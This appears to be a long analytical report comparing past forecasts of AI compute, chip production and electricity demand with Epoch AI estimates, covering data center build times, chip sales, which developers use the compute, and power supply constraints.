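Campus size is a poor guide to what Google can train. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues excluded Google when they called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster, because Google is so good at training across several data centers. Google has four campuses close together in central Ohio, beside Prometheus, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Three sites in Epoch AI's table (Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster) appear to belong to this group. Together they had about 520,000 H100e in June, more than Prometheus.

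### From clearing land to one gigawatt

Epoch AI counts build time from the first visible land clearing or construction to the date facility power first reaches 1 GW. Its dates are approximate. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, and a site may reach 1 GW weeks before the next satellite image. The table applies this definition to the latest estimates, with Abilene for comparison.

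| Site | Work begins | First operation | 1 GW of facility power | Months from start to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | By June 2026 | Under 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 (estimated) | 29 |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (projected) | January 2028 (projected) | 36 |
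| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | By May 2028 (projected) | Up to 58 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | July 2027 (projected) | 63 |

A hyperscale data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to Quartz (2026), so only Colossus 2 was unusually fast. The Prometheus figure is misleading because Meta wasn't trying to build a gigawatt AI site in 2022. Prometheus would take about two and a half years if counted from the change of plan in early 2025.

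Aschenbrenner published his table in June 2024, and his trend reaches 1 GW in August 2026. A company that broke ground the day he published would have had 26 months to reach 1 GW, just enough at New Carlisle's pace. Amazon and Crusoe had both started by the time he published, so the 2026 prediction could come true at an ordinary pace of construction.

His next step, 10 GW, is far harder to reach. The trend reaches it in August 2028, 21 months after November 2026. Colossus 2, the fastest-built campus so far, took about 21 months to reach 1.7 GW of facility power. A 10 GW campus begun in November 2026 would have to be built nearly six times as fast.

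In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain builds on many campuses at once and grows from 2 GW in late 2025 to 6 GW in 2026. The five largest real campuses, each with a different owner, together added about 3.9 GW of facility power between the end of December 2025 and late November 2026. Matching OpenBrain's growth would have taken a construction program about as big as all five combined. A real company could also get capacity from smaller sites, so this doesn't rule out growth of 4 GW in a year.

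### The November 2025 projections and what happened

Projected dates change, so comparing a site only with its latest schedule misses much of the delay. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected the month when each of five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, and those dates are a useful fixed baseline.

| Site | Projected for | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
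| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.76 GW in November, no more growth projected | No date |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81 GW in November, 1 GW now projected for July 2027 | 14 months, if the new date holds |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |

The outcomes use the standard multipliers for cooling. If every site instead used Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3, Prometheus would pass 1 GW in April 2027, 11 months later, and the other months would stay the same.

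All four buildings at Fairwater Atlanta are now running, but they have about a quarter less power than the projection required. Epoch AI had already described the site as borderline, and the shortfall reflects an error in estimating its size rather than a delay. Prometheus, however, is far behind schedule.

Some reports make these modest delays look large by confusing facility power with IT power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Epoch AI's milestone as a gigawatt of IT power, when it is a gigawatt of facility power. New Carlisle didn't reach 1 GW of IT power until October 2026, so this mistake makes the site look nine months late instead of two.

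Epoch AI made most of these projections only a few months ahead, when the buildings were already well advanced. Abilene is the best test of a longer-range projection, since it was projected to take eight more months and took twelve. If Hyperion's remaining time stretched in the same proportion, it would open in the summer of 2028. That is a guess from a single case, but the dates for the big 2028 campuses probably deserve at least that much caution.

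Epoch AI also projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, without naming a month, and this came true about a month before the end of the year. The projection had looked too optimistic in April, when Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100e, or 40% of the projected figure. It had 1.1 million by mid-June, and Epoch AI put it at 1,475,000 in late November.

### Who built the campuses, and who uses them

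Aschenbrenner based his cost estimates on Nvidia chips at Nvidia's prices. But New Carlisle, the largest site by compute for much of the past 18 months, runs on chips that Amazon designed. Counting in H100e adjusts for the difference in speed but doesn't show whether Amazon paid less than an Nvidia customer would have. Epoch AI's estimate of $39.3 billion for the site doesn't show this either, because it works out to Epoch's usual price per gigawatt. Google's chips are also used outside its own campuses. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site had about 126,000 of them at the end of October, equivalent to 293,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

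Aschenbrenner also expected one giant cluster, but Google is among the largest builders without having one. *AI 2027* described a network of connected campuses, which is closer to how Google builds. Meta combines the two approaches. Besides Prometheus and Hyperion, it has at least six medium-sized sites that together have roughly a million H100e, by Epoch AI's estimates from June to November.

The least expected development is that SpaceXAI, the fastest builder, now rents compute to other developers. Both forecasts describe a race in which a leading developer gathers more and more compute for itself. SpaceXAI has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic and has agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays $150 million a month for part of Colossus 2, Heffernan reports. Together, the three deals come to about $28 billion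 a year.

Anthropic is the only listed user of New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which together have about 1.1 million H100e, but it doesn't own the chips at either site. Dean's supplement can account for this because it counts ownership and use separately. The arrangement fits the story in *AI 2027* less well, because rented chips can quickly pass to another company. Either side can end the Google deal with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

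## Chip counts: the world's AI compute and the leading companies' share

Satellite images cover less than half of the world's AI compute and show little about a company that spreads its chips over many ordinary sites. Sales figures cover far more, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them publish enough for outsiders to estimate how many they sell. Dean forecast the world's stock of chips and the leading company's share of it, so sales figures are also the most direct test of those forecasts.

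### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, uses the company's comments to investors to split it among chip models, and divides each amount by an average price. It puts the price of a GB200, one of the main Blackwell models, between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 each, $10 billion of revenue corresponds to about 270,000 chips, or 680,000 H100 equivalents.

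Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper estimate isn't fully independent of Huang's count, because the analysts took that count into account when they set their Hopper prices. Using Huang's numbers instead would add about 900,000 H100e, less than 5% of the world total.

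The other designers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. The analysts therefore estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's financial results, and the price of a TPU from what it costs to make. They rely on outside analysts for Huawei, and they are least sure about Amazon. Most of the estimates have a 90% range that extends about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

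The count covers chips that a designer has delivered, whether or not they are running. Nvidia often delivers to a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips reach a data center and start running. Epoch AI says the count leaves out unsold inventory. The count doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because sales are growing so fast that chips from the past two years make up most of the total.

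### The world total

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

The 2026 rows below are extrapolated from chip deliveries in the last quarter of 2025. The deliveries listed in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million H100e for that quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The 2026 rows apply the 2.5 times rate to the 4.5 million.

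| Date | Sold | Running, if installation takes three months | Running, if it takes six months | Dean's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million | 18 million |
| End of September 2026 | 42 million | 33 million | 26 million | 33 million |
| End of 2026 | 53 million | 42 million | 33 million | 40 million |

Google's chips fit the trend of growth by 2.5 times a year almost exactly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google received 976,000 H100e of TPUs in the last quarter of 2025, and Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in that third quarter.

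The conclusion doesn't depend much on the growth rate. If sales had stopped growing after 2025, the world would still have bought another 18 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to 38 million.

Dean forecast chips produced, so his figures should be compared with the "sold" column. But his forecast of the total stock grows slightly less each year than his production figures imply, as if some older chips were being retired. If no chips are removed, his production adds up to 20 million by the end of 2025 and 45 million by the end of 2026. On that basis, his 2025 forecast was right, and sales passed his 2026 total around the end of October, two months early, a lead smaller than the error in the estimates.

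He was right about 2025 partly because two errors canceled. He assumed a stock of 8.5 million H100e at the start of the year, but Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which means it started under 7 million. (Some of that difference may come from older chips that Epoch's data leave out.) He also forecast sales of 11 million H100e in 2025, and they were about 13 million.

Aschenbrenner predicted more loosely that "tens of millions" of H100e would ship around 2026, and the trend gives 33 million for the year.

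### Whether the counts cover the same chips

Dean's and Epoch AI's conversions to H100e agree for most chips, so the important question is which chips each counts. Dean counts any chip with at least about a quarter of an H100's processing performance.

Epoch AI has no such threshold, but the weak chips it includes add little to the total. In its quarterly data, for example, 20,656 of Google's old TPU v4i chips add only 1,440 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but it considers these far fewer than Google's and Amazon's, so including them could not change the total much either.

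Whether the forecast for China was accurate depends on the measure. *AI 2027* predicted that China would have about 12% of the world's compute, or 3 million H100e, in mid-2026. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 6% of the chips sold, according to a New York Times article quoted by chipbriefing in *Weekly*. But ownership figures usually omit smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. A tenth of the roughly 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would be close to the predicted 3 million.

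Dean's 12% forecast for China was in H100e, so comparing it with a share measured in gigawatts can make China look closer to the forecast than it is. Europe 2031, a later scenario that builds on Dean's work, puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

### More silicon or better chips

Dean expected chip performance per unit of area to grow by a factor of 1.35 each year, and the total chip area produced to grow by a factor of 1.65. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, compared with 2.2 times in Dean's table. Most of the growth beyond Dean's forecast came from making more chips.

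The Blackwell chip, for example, is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, but it consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as an H100, so it is only about 1.26 times as fast per unit of area. Dean put the average chip of 2024 at 0.9 times the H100. Even if every chip sold in 2025 had been a Blackwell, performance per unit of area would have risen only 1.4 times, and chip area would have had to grow 1.9 times to account for the rest.

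The average for 2024 may have been lower than he thought. That year Nvidia sold about a million H20s, Hopper chips it had slowed down so that it could legally sell them in China. A lower starting point would mean a larger gain in efficiency in 2025 and less growth in chip area.

Nvidia's shipments suggest that total silicon area still grew faster than forecast. In 2024 it sold about 2.7 million full-speed Hoppers, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a million H20s. By October 2025 it had shipped 3 million Blackwells, each with two dies about the size of a Hopper's. Even allowing for the Blackwells shipped in late 2024, that is about one and a half times as much silicon as in 2024. This leaves out Hoppers sold in 2025 and everything shipped in the last two months of the year.

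Dean's first guess, that packaging and memory production would double each year, was closer than the 1.65 times he settled on.

Chip efficiency has probably fallen behind his forecast in 2026. He expected the year's average chip to be 1.64 times as fast as an H100 per unit of area. Blackwell falls well short of that, so the forecast depended on large numbers of Rubins, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from Rubin by July. Sales of compute still grew, mostly because companies bought more chips. Higher chip volume also explains most of the third-quarter jump in TPU compute shipped. Broadcom shipped 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, and each was on average about 1.2 times as powerful.

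A chip's performance depends on more than its peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running finished models on long tasks) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The higher estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips. Dean based his number of automated researchers on memory speed, so the hardware for running them may be further ahead of his forecast than the H100e totals suggest.

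### Packaging and memory

If chip area roughly doubled in 2025, the supply of packaging and memory for AI chips must have grown much faster than the 1.6 times a year that TSMC and SK Hynix projected when Dean wrote. He correctly predicted that both companies would beat their projections. He also noted that both kinds of capacity had expanded by 2.5 times in 2024 and predicted a slowdown, which has been milder than he expected.

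Memory now looks like the tighter of the two constraints. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each generation also has more memory, so demand for it rises faster than the number of chips. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, and the B300, a later version of Blackwell, has about 100 more than the B200's 192. Epoch AI estimates that the extra 100 gigabytes adds about $6,000 to the price of a B300.

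High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips, the same basic kind of memory that ordinary computers use, so AI chips compete with other electronics for it. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* reports that analysts expect DRAM demand to rise by 27% in 2026 and say AI has already put supply out of balance. That forecast covers all DRAM, so it doesn't show how much the shortage has reduced AI chip production.

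A severe memory shortage should have slowed growth in AI chip sales. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant, and a lull between the Blackwell and Rubin chip generations could also explain them. The change in prices is clearer, with the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rising by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the rise to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, the memory shortage seems to have made AI chips more expensive without pushing production below Dean's forecast.

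He expected the supply of wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. Europe 2031 also predicts a slowdown, with annual growth in AI compute falling to 1.25 times by 2031, but attributes it to a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. It is too early to test either prediction.

### What the leading developers use

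According to Epoch AI, five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. For its estimates, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' figures, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI spending boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13%.

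Adding Dean's forecast purchases for 2025 to his estimates for the end of 2024 gives Google about 4 million H100e, Meta 2.7 million and xAI 1.5 million. Epoch AI puts Google at about 5 million and Meta at 2.3 million. xAI had only 600,000 to 700,000, less than half of what Dean predicted. His forecasts for the big buyers left very little for everyone else, but only the one for xAI was clearly too high.

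Who uses the chips matters more for the comparison with OpenBrain than who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of use for December 2025. The last column divides each estimate by the 16 million H100e that would have been running if installation takes three months.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range | Share of running chips |
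|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the large ones because the company disclosed its total power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the power to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia had recently sold. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, is 1.64 million H100e, almost the same as the estimate from power. The main risk is that the 1.9 GW includes cooling, in which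 case OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e.

Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity. Yet 1.4 GW is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. It is hard to determine how much of Google's and Meta's compute belongs to their AI labs, so the analysts assume roughly half.

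The five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips running. If installation takes six months, their share was about half. The rest ran the recommendation systems behind Google's and Meta's advertising, smaller companies' language models, image and video generators, and scientific work, among other things. Compute was more concentrated than a year earlier, when, by Dean's estimates, the same five developers used 21% of the world's total. The closest match to his method for the end of 2025 is their share of all the chips sold by then, which was 31%.

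### The leader's share

Dean expected the leading company to have about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world's stock. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million, which was also 9% of the chips sold. His forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 was also close.

The *AI 2027* story was less accurate on compute than the supplement. OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, which is above the top of the estimated range for OpenAI. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, but including that compute would add at most about 25% in most of the estimates, bringing the total to 2.2 million. The story was much more accurate on power. OpenBrain has 2 GW online, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW, or more if its figure leaves out cooling, as it probably does. OpenAI therefore got less computing per watt than the story predicted.

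Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI says would mean roughly another fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, more than the 5.3 million that Dean's growth rate gives for the leading company. Its share of the chips sold would be 13%, compared with the 14% he gives for the period around the end of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, compared with Dean's prediction of $40 billion.

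The best available evidence for 2027 is OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. Dean expects the leading company to need around 10 GW by December 2027. Epoch AI takes OpenAI's forecast to mean 12 GW and calculates that the company's capacity would have to grow 2.5 times a year to reach it, which is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year.

The source of the power is harder to identify. On current schedules, the Stargate sites will supply only about 2 GW by November 2027. Broadcom has a contract to deploy another 1.3 GW of OpenAI's own chips that year, its chief executive said in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Most of the remaining 9 GW or so would have to come from Microsoft and other cloud companies.

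OpenAI could reach a share of 15 to 20% at the end of 2027 without fully meeting its plan. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the leading developers' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. If OpenAI kept to that pace, its share would rise by a third each year, reaching about 15% of the chips sold, or 19% of those running.

The forecast could also hold if another company overtook OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it has agreed to take another 5 GW of Google's chips from 2027. Dean allowed for this in his summary, where he expects the largest two or three developers to have 15 to 20% each of the world's AI compute.

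No developer's compute can grow faster than the world total for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Dean's forecast ends in 2027, well before that limit, so the limit doesn't count against it.

### Investment and financing

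Spending has probably run ahead of both forecasts. Aschenbrenner predicted $500 billion of AI investment a year in about 2026 and Dean predicted $600 billion, while Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Using a narrower definition, the research firm IDC counted only $318 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2025, according to chipbriefing, less than the $400 billion Dean predicted for that year. Paying for the buildout is getting harder even for the largest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Lenders are still willing for now.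 Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion, which closed in June, is for 1 GW. At that price, the rest would cost more than $650 billion.

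## Electricity supply and construction delays

Dean's forecast of the number of chips was close, but he greatly underestimated how much electricity each would use. AI therefore needs more power than he predicted for roughly the same amount of compute.

### How much power the chips need

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at full speed. Dean predicted 15 GW for that date and 29 GW for the end of 2026.

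The estimate starts from each chip's thermal design power, the power it handles at full load. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total for the chips alone at over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption. The analysts multiplied this total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. They based that multiplier on Blackwell racks, and it may be too high for other chips. For a 700-watt H100, it gives 1,750 watts, a quarter more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,400. A multiplier of two would match SemiAnalysis's estimate and lower the world total to 24 GW, still well above Dean's figure.

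Dean assumed that an H100 would need 1 kW and a Blackwell chip 1.7 kW, including cooling. In March 2026, Abilene had 288 MW of facility power for about 100,800 Blackwells, or nearly 2.9 kW each. He expected Rubin, the next generation, to need about 3.3 kW, only a little more than the Abilene figure for Blackwell.

Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet. If installation takes three to six months, those in operation needed 14 to 24 GW, depending on the exact delay and the multiplier. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the world's AI chips were using "tens of gigawatts", about as much as New York State at its peak. That peak is about 31 GW, so AI seems to have reached Dean's total for the end of 2026 around half a year early.

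His forecast of the growth rate was much more accurate than his starting point. He expected AI's power needs to nearly double in 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which tracks data centers by satellite, found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of those designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to at least doubling each year. At that rate, the chips in operation would reach 30 to 50 GW at the end of 2026. The 38 GW in the *AI 2027* story is within that range, and the 29 GW in Dean's supplement is just below it.

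### Electricity consumed in a year

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI worldwide would use electricity equal to 5% of US production in about 2026. The IEA estimates that all the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, equal to almost 12% of US production. Most of that ran ordinary computing, so comparing the total with his prediction for AI alone would make the prediction look far too low.

Gartner, a research firm, estimates that AI servers worldwide used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. The US government expects the country to use 4,248 TWh in 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Gartner's worldwide figure for 2026 equals 4.1% of that US total. If Gartner's figure covers only the servers, adding cooling at Epoch AI's standard multipliers would raise the percentage to between 5 and 6%.

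The IEA's projections lead to a similar answer. The agency expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused data centers tripling their consumption from 2025. The AI-focused centers would then account for about half of the total, according to Our World in Data, which implies that they used roughly 160 TWh in 2025. Their consumption grew 50% that year. The same growth in 2026 would make it equal to 5.6% of US electricity, while the slower average growth the IEA projects would make it equal to 4.7%.

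The prediction in Situational Awareness was therefore about right, though probably for the wrong reasons. Aschenbrenner seems to have counted only one year's chips and assumed they would always run at full power. There are more chips than that, and they don't always run at full power.

His next prediction, 20% in about 2028, looks much too high. Steady growth from 5% to 20% would reach 10% in 2027, but Gartner forecasts 258 TWh for that year, which is 5.9% of expected US consumption, or about 8% with a generous allowance for cooling.

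AI's share of electricity used in the United States is smaller because some of the chips are abroad. Ostrovsky puts it at a few percent, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

### The United States in 2027

Dean predicted that AI would need 50 GW in the United States at the end of 2027. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected only 20 to 30 GW by then, four to six times the 5 GW or so it thought US AI data centers were already using. Epoch AI had published that estimate of current use in August with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, according to Modern Power Systems.

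The 5 GW figure for the United States now looks much too low. It is about a sixth of the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated for the world's chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025.

Longer-range forecasts have risen too. EPRI and Epoch AI thought US AI capacity could pass 50 GW by 2030. A year later, Ostrovsky wrote that it could reach 100 GW by then if the trend continues. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

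The best recent forecast, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), covers US data centers of every kind. It puts their demand at 31 GW in 2025, 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027, and assumes that they use 70% of their capacity. That implies a capacity of about 44 GW in 2025, 58 GW in 2026 and 95 GW in 2027. Dean's 50 GW for AI would be a little over half of the 2027 capacity. The country could reach it if AI uses most of the new data centers, but more than 36 GW would have to open in 2027 alone, over four times as much as opened in 2025.

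Epoch AI's range will probably be too low. US AI capacity would be about 18 to 29 GW at the end of 2026 if between half and three-quarters of the AI capacity running at the end of 2025 was in the United States, and if AI takes most of the capacity Goldman Sachs expects the country to add in 2026. Epoch AI gave nearly the same range for a year later.

| Quantity | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
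| World AI capacity, end of 2025 | 15 GW (Dean) | 24–30 GW for all chips sold, 14–24 GW for those running |
| World AI capacity, end of 2026 | 29 GW (Dean), 38 GW (*AI 2027* story) | 30–50 GW running (extrapolated) |
| World AI consumption in 2026 | 5% of US production (Situational Awareness) | 4–6% |
| New US AI power draw during 2025 | Over 5 GW (AI Futures Project) | At most about 6 GW, if all new capacity was for AI |
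| US AI capacity, end of 2026 | 33 GW (*AI 2027* story) | About 18–29 GW (rough estimate) |
| US AI capacity, end of 2027 | 50 GW (Dean) | Possible if AI takes most of the new capacity |

The 2025 figure for new power draw is 70% of the 8.5 GW of capacity that US data centers of all kinds added that year.

### How a site gets connected

A developer usually starts by asking the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and the power plants behind them could handle the extra load during the year's hours of highest demand. If they couldn't, someone has to build more lines or plants. The site also needs a substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the buildings can use.

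The country looks only slightly short of power plants nationally. S&P Global counts requests for about 85 GW of new data center capacity by 2030 and a 15 GW shortfall in generation. But serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of generation, because some plants will be out of service at any time, and much of the spare generation is in the wrong regions. Developers want to build a disproportionate share of the new sites where the grid is already strained, such as in the PJM region, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped accepting new data center connections, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

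Utilities also find it hard to tell how much of the demand is real. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site. Those who build often ask for a bigger connection than they will need at first, then take years to fill the buildings with servers. A utility that built for every request would leave its other customers paying for equipment nobody used.

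Electrical transformers used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI. Amazon brought its New Carlisle site to 1 GW in 25 months, so a large company can evidently avoid the full wait, perhaps by ordering before it breaks ground. Smaller developers may not be able to order equipment for a site they haven't yet secured. China makes more of this equipment than any other country, so trade restrictions are a further risk.

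Developers who generate their own power also need air permits. Under the Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter permitting. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit in a few hours. Data centers therefore keep diesel for emergencies and use natural gas when they need to run their own plant every day.

### Whether gas is a quick way out

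Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas to solve the power shortage he expected. In Situational Awareness, he calculated that the gas already coming from the Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, could generate just under 150 GW. Combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam, could generate 250 GW from the same gas. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish them in ten months.

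Situational Awareness expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, but still estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion and that companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years.

Since then, gas turbines have become scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a "supply crunch" that makes it unclear whether on-site gas is faster than waiting for a grid connection. Satellite images show developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned for US data centers.

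On-site plants also need more capacity than the load they serve. The power an AI data center draws can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and the site has no grid to draw on when a turbine breaks down. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. A 10 GW cluster would therefore need 13 to 17 GW of gas plants, and a 100 GW cluster at least 130 GW. Batteries can smooth the fastest swings, but they run down after a few hours.

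The IEA expects on-site gas to supply data centers with 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. That might be enough for one or two 10 GW clusters if it were all in the right places. Aschenbrenner's trend gives a 100 GW cluster for that year, which would need nearly four times the top of the IEA's range.

Plants connected to the grid could add more. Meta, for example, is paying for 7.5 GW of gas plants in Louisiana, but it committed to most of them only in March 2026. If those take the two years that Aschenbrenner allowed, they will open in spring 2028, and turbine shortages could delay them. Waits for gas supplies or gas plants have already held up two other large projects, Prometheus and Stargate's New Mexico campus.

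### The turbines at Colossus

Colossus in Memphis is the best example of how quickly a data center can open with on-site gas power. Gas turbines let the company then called xAI open its first site there in about four months.

According to Ostrovsky, the turbines had no pollution controls. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers analyzed air quality for TIME and found that nitrogen dioxide levels had spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after the turbines arrived. This before-and-after comparison can't show exactly how much of the increase came from the turbines, but they are an obvious source.

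Epoch AI notes that the company may also have started using some of the turbines before it had permits for them. If so, it was fast partly because it skipped a step that other companies wait for. A company that installs pollution controls and waits for its permits would probably take longer than four months.

The same approach has since worked on a larger scale at Colossus 2, which had about 900 MW of generating capacity before it joined the public grid. The grid couldn't easily have supplied it sooner, since Goldman Sachs counts Tennessee among the markets already too short of power to take many new data centers. Aschenbrenner was right that gas could power a large cluster quickly, at least at about a tenth of the size he projected for 2028.

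### How much capacity opens late

Delays are common. Goldman Sachs analyzed records from Aterio, a company that tracks individual data centers through permits, official announcements and satellite images. About 72% of the data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters did so on time. The bank's analysts expect delays to get worse, with 60% of the capacity scheduled for the coming year opening on time and about half of the capacity scheduled over the next two years.

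NYU DRI gives a similar figure, saying that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames electrical equipment. Goldman Sachs says the most common causes of delay are supply-chain shortages, labor shortages, and developers who apply in several places and drop all but one. The two explanations overlap, since transformers and turbines are part of the supply chain, but Goldman Sachs doesn't single out power. A shortage of electricians would delay a building even if the utility had enough electricity.

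The share of projects that run late also doesn't show how late they are. New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 reached 1 GW two to four months after the dates Epoch AI had projected, and all three would count as late in a survey like this. NYU DRI's figure combines delays with cancellations, which are far more serious for a forecast.

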